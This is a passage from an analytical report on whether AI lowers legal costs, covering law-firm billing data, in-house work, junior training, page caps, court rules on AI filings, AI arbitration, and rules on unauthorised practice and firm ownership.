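The real saving is $1,000, or ten hours at $100 each. With hourly billing at the old rate, the client gets all of that plus $1,500 of the firm's former profit. With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the whole saving until a competitor offers a lower price. The last row shows the outcome Curl and colleagues expect in adversarial work.

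A busy firm loses less than the table suggests. If another client buys the ten free hours at $250, the firm earns $1,500 on them after costs, and its profit is the same as before. Because hours are rising, many large firms can afford to bill each matter honestly for less time. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026), two Norton Rose Fulbright officials say that "if AI saves time, that savings passes to the client". But if the hourly rate rises by 9.8% in the same year, AI must cut the hours by more than about 9% before the client's bill falls.

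Hourly billing still accounts for 90% of the money clients spend on law firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *The 2000 hour problem*. Of the small and midsized firms in the 8am data, 47.7% billed only by the hour in the first half of 2026, slightly more than a year earlier. Another 10.3% billed only by flat fee, and the rest used both. Flat fees made up 15% of all invoices, down from 16%.

AI has changed few firms' pricing. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a survey by Clio, which sells practice-management software, in which 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had not adjusted their pricing for AI. However, in 8am's March 2026 survey, reported by Business Wire, nearly half of lawyers expected AI to change billing, 25% through fewer hours per matter and 22% through a shift to other kinds of fee.

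In Britain and Ireland, fixed fees cover 53% of matters and hourly billing covers 32%, according to Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026). The contrast with America is probably smaller than it looks, because the 8am figure counts invoices rather than matters, and an hourly matter can produce an invoice every month. Clio encourages firms to adopt fixed fees, which protect their income when its software saves them time.

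Whether a firm charges a flat fee depends largely on the kind of work. Flat fees made up 87.7% of invoices at traffic firms and 64% at immigration firms, compared with 6.7% in civil litigation and 2.8% in family law. According to 8am, this is because firms can set a price in advance only for work that is predictable and limited. Adversarial work can still be billed this way, since about half of criminal defence firms' invoices are flat fees. In civil lawsuits, however, the opponent often makes the work unpredictable.

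Fixed fees are most common for routine work, and a firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the savings from AI at first. A client buying a simple will, for example, benefits only after lawyers start to compete on price.

### Whether clients are paying less

Client surveys have given conflicting results on whether law firms' use of AI saves clients money. Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corp Law Depts* describes a 2025 survey of 657 in-house lawyers and other legal staff in 30 countries. According to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*, 59% of them had seen no savings from their law firms' use of AI. Pasternak's *New Research* (2026), written for Everlaw, draws on a survey of 300 people in American legal departments and reports that law firms are passing savings along. The change may be real, but the two surveys covered different groups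 of people. Everlaw sells AI software for handling documents in lawsuits, so it benefits if companies believe such software lowers their bills.

LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi are pressing law firms to show how AI has reduced their bills. Citi asks firms bidding for its work to explain their AI savings, and Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly fees. A bank that sends a firm millions of dollars of work a year can insist on this, but a small business with one lawsuit can't.

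Many firms could not answer the banks precisely even if they wanted to. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) describes interviews that BARBRI, a company that sells legal training, conducted with ten leaders at nine firms. Nearly all the firms had given their lawyers AI tools, but almost none could measure whether the lawyers worked differently as a result.

Lawyers appear to be spending some of their saved time on billable work. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) projects that lawyers will bill 42% of an eight-hour day in 2026, up from 39% in 2025 and 28% in 2016. The increase since 2025 is about 14 minutes a day. Firms using Clio's AI also earned 8.1% more per lawyer than comparable firms without it, or roughly $1,800 a month, but successful firms may be more likely to buy the software. If AI does cause the difference, the money could come from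 new clients who would otherwise have gone without help, or from higher bills for existing ones.

Large firms seem to gain more from AI. In Clio's survey, nearly 60% of the largest firms but fewer than 33% of small ones reported that AI had raised their revenue, according to Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. These are lawyers' own judgements, and in a year when revenue rose by 12.4% anyway, lawyers at a large firm could easily credit AI with growth that had other causes.

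In the 8am data, firms with at least 11 employees recorded slightly fewer hours than a year before but billed nearly 12% more, because they invoiced 49% of their recorded time instead of 44%. Nothing shows that AI was responsible, but a client of such a firm could have paid more for a matter that took less time.

No study seems to have shown that clients pay less for the same outcome when their law firms use AI. A company's legal spending can also fall because it had fewer disputes, settled earlier or did more of the work itself. Liability insurers could test this, because they pay for thousands of similar lawsuits and hire many firms to defend them. If those firms adopted AI at different times, an insurer could compare each firm's fees and settlements before and after adoption.

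### Work that clients take back

Clients can also keep savings by not hiring a law firm. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) finds that 86% of American legal departments use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024 in similar surveys. In the 2025 survey, 64% expected to rely less on law firms. The kinds of work they saw an opportunity to take back follow the line between routine and adversarial work fairly closely:

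| Work | Share who saw an opportunity to bring it in-house |
|---|---|
| Drafting | 78% |
| Contract management | 71% |
| Legal research | 62% |
| Parts of litigation | 29% |
| Parts of mergers and acquisitions | 29% |

AI may not be the main reason for the gap, since a company with two lawsuits a year has never had much reason to employ its own trial lawyers. But the table suggests where clients expect to need outside experts, and it implies that large companies may save money on routine work even if no law firm cuts its fees.

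Most of that saving may come from avoiding the firm's margin. Suppose a company pays a firm $400 an hour for 100 hours of contract review, or $40,000. The company's own lawyer, who costs $150 an hour, could do the work for $15,000 without AI. If AI cuts the time to 60 hours, the cost falls to $9,000. Moving the work in-house saves $25,000, and AI saves another $6,000. But AI may also make the move possible for a legal department that did not have 100 hours to spare.

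Planning to take work back is also easier than doing it. TechDash's *80% of In-House Teams Plan to Bring Law Firm Work Back In-House* reports a 2026 survey of 516 senior in-house lawyers paid for by Axiom, whose business is supplying lawyers to such teams. But Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) reports a survey published by the consultancy FTI and the software company Relativity, which both sell services to legal departments. In that survey, 47% of legal chiefs said they relied on outside providers to handle increases in work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier. Both findings can be true if legal work is growing faster than departments can absorb it.

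The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession reports that only 37% of legal departments expected to increase their outside spending, down from 58%, yet profits at the 100 highest-grossing firms have risen by about 54% since 2019. If companies bring the cheaper work in-house, their law firms will be left with a more expensive mix, and average rates can rise even if no client pays more for the same advice.

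### Hiring, and cuts to support staff

Large firms have not replaced their junior lawyers with software. In the second quarter of 2026, hours rose by 4.3% for associates and by 6.0% for non-equity partners (who have the title but no ownership share), according to Arvizu. Equity partners' hours fell by 1.2%. Spending on technology and knowledge management rose by 11.6% at the same time. Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells AI tools to these firms, calls the effect of AI so far "additive rather than substitutive".

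The surveys are less clear about the number of lawyers. In Thomson Reuters' figures for the first quarter, total hours rose by 2.7% while hours per lawyer fell by 0.4%, which implies about 3% more lawyers. Wells Fargo found that headcount fell slightly in the same quarter and that the average lawyer billed 1.2% more hours, according to ABA Journal's *Surge in BigLaw's first-quarter revenues, new Wells Fargo data shows*. The Wells Fargo findings are hard to reconcile with a 4.8% rise in total hours over the half-year, so headcount may have grown more slowly rather than fallen.

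The 100 highest-grossing firms cut recruitment spending and slowed their hiring in early 2026, while the next hundred spent more on recruitment. Cornfield (2026), in *U.S. Law Firms on Pace for Another Record Year of Office Leasing*, reports that leasing by law firms rose 23% in the third quarter. A firm that expected to need far fewer people would probably hesitate to sign a long lease, although firms that want staff back in the office also need more space.

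Support staff have been more exposed. Clifford Chance announced in November 2025 that it would cut about a tenth of its business services staff in London, and Baker McKenzie announced in February 2026 that it would cut hundreds of such jobs worldwide. Both firms gave AI as one of their reasons. Companies that are cutting costs anyway may present the cuts as modernisation, so these announcements do not show how many of the jobs AI took over.

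### Who pays for juniors to learn

For now, associates' rising hours do not suggest that firms have stopped giving them work. But nobody knows how much of that time they spend on tasks that develop their judgement. An associate who used to read 5,000 emails may now check a model's summary of them, and both tasks are billable.

Clients used to pay for much of junior lawyers' training through hourly billing. In the contract dispute surveyed by the National Center for State Courts, a junior lawyer spends 40 hours on discovery, which costs the client $7,400. If AI does half of that work, the client stops paying for 20 hours of practice, and the firm has to decide whether to pay for those hours itself.

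Roberts and Wilkins call the result a coordination failure. For example, training a junior lawyer for three years might cost a firm $300,000 more than giving the same work to AI, and the trained lawyer might then bring in $400,000 more than their pay for whichever firm employs them. If there is a 60% chance that the lawyer stays, the firm can expect only $240,000 back, so it is better off not training anyone. But the profession as a whole loses $100,000 for each lawyer who goes untrained. Training would pay for itself if at least 75% of lawyers stayed, so firms with low turnover have the best reason to keep training them.

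Roberts and Wilkins expect the traditional pyramid, with many juniors under a few partners, to change shape. Firms want a diamond, with a wide middle band of experienced lawyers who direct AI. If training breaks down, they could end up with what Roberts and Wilkins call a barbell, with the middle generation missing. The growth in non-equity partners' hours looks a little like a move towards the diamond, but it may have little to do with AI. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) describes firms deliberately keeping the number of equity partners low and profiting from a larger group working under them.

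Students in the Minnesota trial wrote better memos after using AI to read their sources, so juniors may be able to learn with less drudgery. But it takes years to become a lawyer clients trust with a settlement, so even if firms had stopped training juniors in 2025, the shortage of experts would not yet affect fees.

### Why rates are rising

If AI were making judgement more valuable, rates would rise, but several other things would also raise them. The most obvious is a busy market for deals. Wells Fargo's consultants attribute a meaningful part of the new work to data centres and to companies raising capital for AI. Curriden (2026) reports in *Law Firms in Texas 'Off to a Very Strong Start'* that corporate lawyers in Texas had a record half-year for mergers and share and bond offerings. If such deals were raising rates, lawyers would be earning more because their clients are investing in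 AI, regardless of how AI affects legal work.

The deal market does not fully explain the growth in rates. Growth in merger work dropped by five percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *US Law Firms Post Record 2025 Profits as Warning Signs Emerge*, but growth in worked rates only fell from 7.4% to 7.1%. One quarter is a short period to judge by, especially since firms usually set their rates once a year.

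Rising costs are another explanation for higher billing rates. The Law Reporters' *Law Firm Revenues Soar as Billing Rates Hit Records* (2025) describes firms using higher rates to cover lawyers' pay and expensive AI tools. Spending on pay rose by 8.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and competition for star partners adds to that spending. But a firm cannot raise its prices just because its costs rise, since clients can go elsewhere. Firms bid for star partners because clients will follow them and pay more for their judgement, a trusted relationship or a famous name. So this explanation partly overlaps with the view that judgement is becoming more valuable.

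Mergers can also distort the figures. If a firm with revenue of $1 billion absorbs one with $100 million, its revenue grows by 10% even if no client pays more. A merged firm may charge the smaller firm's clients the larger firm's rates, which raises average rates without any change in the lawyers' skill.

The recent increases in average rates are unlikely to be the result of firms billing fewer junior hours, which also raises the average. In the second quarter, associates' hours grew while those of equity partners, who usually charge the most, fell. That should have lowered the average, yet worked rates rose by 7.1%.

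These facts slightly favour the view that expert judgement is keeping its value over the view that it is becoming less scarce. The most expensive firms are raising prices fastest, and companies mostly plan to bring drafting and research in-house while leaving litigation to outside firms. If AI had already made an ordinary lawyer's advice as good as an expert's, clients should be moving to cheaper firms. Some did in 2025, but in early 2026 demand grew more slowly at midsize firms than at larger ones.

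The evidence that AI has raised the value of judgement is much weaker. Fees grew about as fast in 2024 as in 2026, although the tools improved enormously in between. Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that if AI removed the easier tasks, there would be fewer lawyers, each earning more. Large firms have raised pay by about 5% per lawyer, but most of the evidence suggests they are still adding lawyers, as they would in a boom in demand. A slump in deals would be more informative. If senior lawyers' rates kept rising while firms cut associates' hours, AI would probably be making judgement scarcer relative to drafting. If senior rates fell first, clients would probably have found a substitute for judgement.

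## Rules that could let savings reach clients

In the contest model, AI's savings disappear because both sides are free to write more when each page costs less. A rule that stopped them from doing so should let their clients keep the savings.

### A cap of 250 pages

In the example of a $100,000 dispute, each side spends $25,000 whether a page costs $100 or $50, because at the lower cost it writes 500 pages instead of 250. Suppose the court refuses to read more than 250 pages from either side. Both will write up to the limit, because the 250th page adds $100 to a side's expected winnings and costs only $50. Each side therefore spends 250 × $50 = $12,500. Each side is still equally likely to win, and each client can expect to keep $37,500 after costs instead of $25,000.

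That result assumes two equally good cases that take equally long to explain. Suppose instead that one side needs 100 pages of technical background before its arguments count for anything. Or suppose that the evidence is lopsided, and is worth as much as 150 pages to one side and 50 to the other before the lawyers begin. With pages at $50, the model gives these results:

| Side | Chance of winning, no cap | Spending, no cap | Chance of winning, 250-page cap | Spending, 250-page cap |
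|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either side in an even case | 50% | $25,000 | 50% | $12,500 |
| Side that needs 100 pages of background | 50% | $30,000 | 37.5% | $12,500 |
| Side with the better evidence | 50% | $17,500 | 57% | $12,500 |

The side with the complicated case loses more often under the cap, although its case is no weaker. It still ends up with more money on average ($25,000 after costs instead of $20,000) because it spends much less. Under a tighter cap of 150 pages, it would win only a quarter of the time and could expect $17,500, which is less than it would get with no cap.

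The last row shows that a cap can also make results more accurate. Without one, the side with the weaker evidence compensates by writing 100 more pages than its opponent. So a cap's effect on accuracy depends on whether the pages it removes would have explained the evidence or obscured it.

Lawyers could also use the time they save to polish the 250 pages they are allowed. If polishing keeps helping them win cases, spending will climb back towards $25,000, because the court has capped the pages but not the hours.

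### Limits on filings and discovery

Courts already limit the length of many filings, but a limit on each document does not stop lawyers from filing more documents. Federal cases with lawyers on both sides had 23% more early docket entries in 2025 than before AI. A page limit for the whole case would be closer to the model. It would lower the cost of an outcome for both clients and give the judge less to read, but it would disadvantage people whose cases are hard to explain. Judges could allow those people extra pages, although lawyers would then argue about who deserves them.

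A cost-based limit on discovery lets requests grow as review gets cheaper, so the saving can disappear. If the judge instead limits the number of documents, say to the bakery's 40,000 emails, the bakery keeps the saving. But a strict limit on documents hurts whoever has to prove a case from the other side's files, such as an employee who alleges discrimination.

Curl and colleagues suggest that judges could also make cases less adversarial with powers they already have. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint a special master, a neutral person who manages part of a case. A master could settle disagreements about AI-assisted document review before they lead to a series of motions. If the parties pay the master $400 an hour for 20 hours, and their lawyers charge $290 an hour, the master has to save the two sides about 28 hours of lawyers' time in total to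 cover the fee. That saving seems likely in a dispute over a bank's email but unlikely in one over a $20,000 debt.

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges can appoint a neutral expert whom both sides pay. Suppose the bakery and the machine maker would each spend $15,000 on an engineer to testify about why the packing line is slow. One neutral engineer at the same price would cost them $7,500 each. But if each side also hired its own engineer for $15,000 to attack the neutral one's report, each would spend $22,500, which is 50% more than without the neutral engineer. A neutral expert's mistake can also do more damage than a partisan expert's, since the judge has less reason to doubt the report.

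### Orders and penalties for AI filings

Courts have mostly responded to AI filings by regulating the use of AI, not how much people file. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes three approaches. Some courts forbid people to prepare filings with generative AI, some require them to disclose its use and confirm that they have checked the result, and some only remind them that the ordinary rules apply. The Illinois Supreme Court took the last approach. Under its policy, AI use "should not be discouraged" and filings need not disclose it, but everyone is accountable for what they submit.

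One Texas court requires a lawyer licensed in the state to verify anything AI contributed to a filing, even when the filer is representing themselves. Someone who used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer must then find a lawyer or write the filing without AI. The court and the opponent might save time, but only by shifting the burden to the people least able to bear it. Curl and colleagues make the same objection to bans and to disclosure rules that judges enforce with penalties.

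Disclosure makes more sense for evidence than for drafting, because a judge can look up a citation but cannot easily tell whether someone has altered a recording. In Cabarrus County, North Carolina, a court order lets lawyers and litigants draft arguments with AI without saying so, but requires them to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered evidence, generally 90 days before trial, which gives the other side time to hire an expert. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a case in which self-represented plaintiffs repeatedly submitted a video of someone reciting an absent witness's words as if it were real testimony.

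Financial penalties move costs back to the person who caused them, which is fairer than leaving them with the opponent. But the opponent may recover only part of those costs, and a litigant without money may pay nothing. Verisign and ICANN, for example, recovered less than a third of what they asked for. Penalties also punish false citations and bad faith, but they don't limit the number of accurate, sincere arguments, and an excess of those may cause much of the extra work.

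### Arbitration with an AI draft

People can also settle a dispute out of court through arbitration, where they agree to let a private decision-maker resolve it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that runs such cases, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

The AI summarises the parties' submissions and identifies the issues. The parties correct the summary, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis and issues the award. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

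AAA's *AI Arbitrator* advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the AAA's estimate that a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. The time savings do not match, and both figures come from the AAA, which sells the service. Savings claimed before the first award are best treated as forecasts.

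If the forecasts are right, this option would lower the cost of reaching an outcome, since a case without hearings gives lawyers fewer ways to escalate. But both sides must consent, which limits how often that will happen. A company that expects its opponent to run out of money has no reason to agree to a cheap procedure once a dispute has begun. Parties are more likely to agree when they sign the original contract, before either knows who will benefit from delay.

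Consumers and employees, however, often have to accept arbitration clauses in contracts they cannot negotiate. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes. A worker might get a decision in a month at very little cost but lose the right to have a judge hear the case. Whether the worker is better off depends on how likely they were to reach a judge otherwise.

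Courts may also undo awards that rely too heavily on AI, and a second round of litigation would wipe out the savings. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for this reason. In the United States, legal scholars disagree about whether the Federal Arbitration Act allows an AI to arbitrate. One argues that it doesn't, because the statute refers to arbitrators with human pronouns. The AAA's design avoids much of this problem by having a person issue the award.

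The AAA also offers a simulator that predicts a result from one party's submission. It could help people settle early, or make them overconfident because the prediction leaves out the other side's case.

### Faster judges, and more of them

Judges are beginning to use AI themselves. Saxena reports that Harry Surden, a law professor, told a conference in April 2026 that over 60% of federal judges had used it at least once in their work. That figure does not measure how many rely on it. A survey of 135 judges in San Diego County had a response rate of only 10% to 12%. Several of the judges who had tried AI stopped using it because it produced inaccurate information.

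The federal judge Xavier Rodriguez tested AI on a voting rights case he had tried without a jury. Denning reports that the AI summarised the testimony in seconds, with references to the record, while an intern took far longer but wrote a more focused summary. After publishing his ruling, Rodriguez had the AI draft findings on one of the claims, and he judged the draft too broad and in places superficial. He published these results in 2025, so current models would probably do better. He also worried that a judge who reads an AI draft first may become anchored to it, and a more convincing draft could make that worse.

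Checking also takes time. In March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied.

Faster judging saves public money and shortens the wait, but it doesn't necessarily lower clients' bills. If AI let judges absorb 500 pages in the time they now need for 250, courts might raise the page limit, and each side in the example would go back to spending $25,000. Clients with weaker lawyers could also lose out if judges rely more on AI to weigh arguments, because the AI judges in the 24,000 simulated arguments were very open to persuasion by better advocates.

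Hiring more judges would shorten queues without having machines decide cases, but it moves the cost to taxpayers. Curl and colleagues cite Yonathan Arbel's calculation that spending all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid on the $9.4 billion federal court system would increase its capacity by at most 30%, when capacity would probably need to double. Diverting that money would also take lawyers away from poor people to give everyone quicker hearings. Curl and colleagues think the money could come from elsewhere, such as a tax on legal services or on investors who finance lawsuits. Clients would probably pay part of a tax on legal services through higher fees.

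The need for more judges also varies by court. Shah and Levy found that, despite the extra filings, federal cases were not ending more slowly in their first six months. State courts have a stronger case for more judges, since panellists at the conference Saxena covered said some state judges face more than 100 cases in a morning.

### Who may give legal advice

Rules on the unauthorised practice of law forbid unlicensed people from doing legal work for others. In Utah, legal work includes applying the law to someone's particular circumstances to advise them or draft documents for them. A chatbot that tells a tenant how to recover a deposit arguably does legal work under this definition.

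Curl and colleagues describe how the uncertainty can stop even simple help. In New York, people sued over a debt can respond by ticking boxes on a form, but one box asks about "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to explain the form. It won an injunction on free speech grounds, then lost it when an appeals court ruled that the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. The document company LegalZoom has faced lawsuits over unauthorised practice in several states since 2011.

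Prosecutions for unauthorised practice of law are rare. An August 2026 draft report in the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's papers for its *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) points out that tax software applies law to a user's facts and nobody proposes to ban it. But the draft finds that the risk of prosecution deters investors and legal aid groups from using AI. It recommends exempting AI tools that carry clear warnings that they are not lawyers, can make mistakes and do not create attorney-client privilege.

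Texas exempts software that is clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer. Colorado's regulator has promised not to prosecute providers for three years if they meet certain conditions, including quality checks, but the promise excludes matters such as those involving jail or child custody. New York's legislators are considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots, which could shut down Depositron, a tool that helps tenants recover deposits.

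For routine work, an exemption should lower the cost of an outcome, because a person who needs a simple will can get one without paying for a lawyer's time. In disputes, it would mostly help people who now have no lawyer. The tenant might get the deposit back for almost nothing, but the landlord would have to pay to answer claims that tenants used to drop. In the contest model, narrowing the gap between the two sides in this way can raise total spending and still leave the weaker side much better off.

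Warnings protect the provider better than the user. A user who gets bad advice from a tool can sue in theory, but according to the Utah draft, people who represent themselves probably could not afford to. Courts also disagree about whether an opponent can demand to see someone's conversations with a chatbot. In 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to treat such conversations as privileged, while one in Michigan protected a litigant's because they revealed her thinking about the case. A person who tells a chatbot about a weakness in their case may therefore have to disclose that conversation to the other side.

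Curl and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Joseph Avery and others to let anyone, including AI systems, provide any legal service except representing a client in court. England and Wales already allow some of this, since giving legal advice there requires no licence. Lawyers who charge for simple advice would lose business, which may be one reason for the existing rules. The Utah draft cites research that found lawyers report unauthorised practice more often than consumers do.

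### Who may own a law firm

Most states also forbid lawyers to share ownership or fees with non-lawyers, usually under a version of Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules, so a law firm there can't sell shares to outside investors to raise money for software. Rasa Legal, which clears people's criminal records, told the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform that engineers who work on language models cost $300,000 to $400,000 a year (*Workgroup Meeting* on ownership, 2026). Rasa charges $500 a case and says it has served tens of thousands of clients.

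Two states loosened these rules in 2020. Arizona repealed its ownership rule and began licensing firms with outside owners. Utah created a sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved providers could get waivers from the ownership rule, the rules on unauthorised practice, or both. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that between 2022 and April 2025 the number of authorised providers rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona and fell from 39 to 11 in Utah.

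The fall in Utah came from tighter rules, after which the sandbox turned down roughly 90% of applications. The fall also overstates how many providers left, because about 19 kept ownership waivers outside the sandbox, according to the Utah committee's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Nobody checks how many of those 19 are still active. Their waivers end with the sandbox on 14 August 2027 unless the court extends them.

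The trial produced little recorded harm. In *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) count 76,216 services by January 2024 and 14 complaints, nine of which alleged harm. They also report a rate of one complaint per 4,011 services, which implies 19 complaints, but both totals are small. A low number of complaints doesn't prove the work was good, because clients often can't tell whether a lawyer served them well. Regulators audited quality only three times, and found the services at least satisfactory.

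The sandbox barely tested AI. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about four fifths of the services, and no provider launched a service that worked with little or no lawyer involvement. The Utah draft report concludes that the trial was ahead of its time because it began before useful language models were on sale. When the models arrived, consumers used them directly and nobody applied for a waiver.

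Supporters of outside ownership expect more competition and cheaper help for people who now go without (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms*, 2026). Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca's *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2025) finds that new technology and pricing help providers reach individuals and small businesses. But the growth in Arizona is in the number of licences, which does not show whether clients paid less. In April 2026 the Utah committee agreed that there was not enough evidence of a direct effect on access to justice. Some members wavered a month later, after hearing from Rasa and an Arizona firm that combines legal and financial advice.

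Whether savings reach clients also depends on the kind of work that attracts investors. Stanford Law School reports that Arizona's new firms are increasingly concentrated in personal injury and mass claims, and that private equity and litigation financiers own more of them. This work is adversarial, so much of the new money may go into advertising and fighting cases. Injured people may find a lawyer more easily, but if the lawyer takes a fixed percentage of the award, cheaper drafting raises the firm's profit and leaves the client's share unchanged.

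Outside ownership therefore seems most likely to lower costs in routine work such as clearing criminal records. Other states remain unconvinced, and Tennessee decided against it in October 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms*). If Utah lets its waivers lapse, clients could lose access to firms that depend on outside money.

### Human judges as the limit on speed

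Even if legal work became almost free, disputes could move only as fast as judges decide them. Curl and colleagues think people should accept that limit rather than replace judges with AI. They argue that the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts, that models can hallucinate, and that whoever controls a model could secretly influence its rulings. They also have moral objections, and they acknowledge that their position is a value judgement. Unikowsky, who thinks AI can argue before the Supreme Court, writes that he is not quite ready for AI judges either.

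The contest model suggests another argument for human judges. A judge who can read only so much works like a page limit, because beyond some point extra filings stop affecting the result. If a machine weighed every page, both sides would have an incentive to write more.

But the court could limit how much it lets the machine read. The savings come from the limit, so a page limit would work whether a human or a machine decides the case. Cost therefore gives little support to the argument for human judges, which has to rest on legitimacy, accountability and the quality of decisions.

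The strongest reason to relax the limit is that waiting is expensive, especially for people with little money. A large company can wait three years for a ruling, while the bakery may have to accept a poor offer to meet its payroll. People are also less involved in deciding cases than they are in principle. Curl and colleagues describe state courts that, faced with large numbers of debt cases, have delegated them to assistants or run "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence. In Los Angeles, a default judgment gets about four minutes. A defendant in such a court would lose very little by accepting a decision from AI, and might get a more careful reading of the file.

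Curl and colleagues are open to offering AI decisions as a separate track for people who choose it, partly because this would allow comparisons with human judges on speed, cost and satisfaction. The people who chose AI would probably have simpler cases, so a raw comparison would make it look better than it is. A court could make a fairer comparison by taking small disputes in which both sides volunteer, randomly assigning half to a human judge and the rest to the AI, and letting anyone who lost before the AI appeal to a person. If the judges hearing appeals did not know which decisions came from the AI, the share of its decisions they overturned would show how much accuracy was lost in saving time.
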